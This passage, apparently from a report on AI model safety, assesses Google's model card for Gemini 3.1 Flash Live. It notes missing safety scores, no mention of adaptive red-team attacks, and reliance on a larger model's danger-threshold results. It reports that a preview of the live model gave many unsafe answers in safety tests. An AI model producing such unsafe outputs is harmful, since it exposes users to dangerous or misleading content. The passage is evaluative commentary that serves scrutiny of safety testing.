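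Google has published less about the safety of its live models. The March 26, 2026 version of its model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live lists six kinds of content that Google's policies aim to prevent, including hate speech, dangerous instructions and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. The card describes automated tests, tests by specialist teams and a review before release. It gives scores for skills such as reasoning about speech, but none for safety, and it doesn't mention whether testers could adapt their attacks.

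For the most severe risks, Google relied on its evaluation of a more capable model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had not reached the company's danger thresholds. That is a reasonable argument about what the live model can do, but it doesn't show how reliably the live model refuses. A preview of the live model gave many unsafe answers in the STOU tests. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a newer card, updated on September 24, 2026, for the audio family that includes Gemini 3.8 Live, so the March card describes an earlier generation than the one Google now offers.
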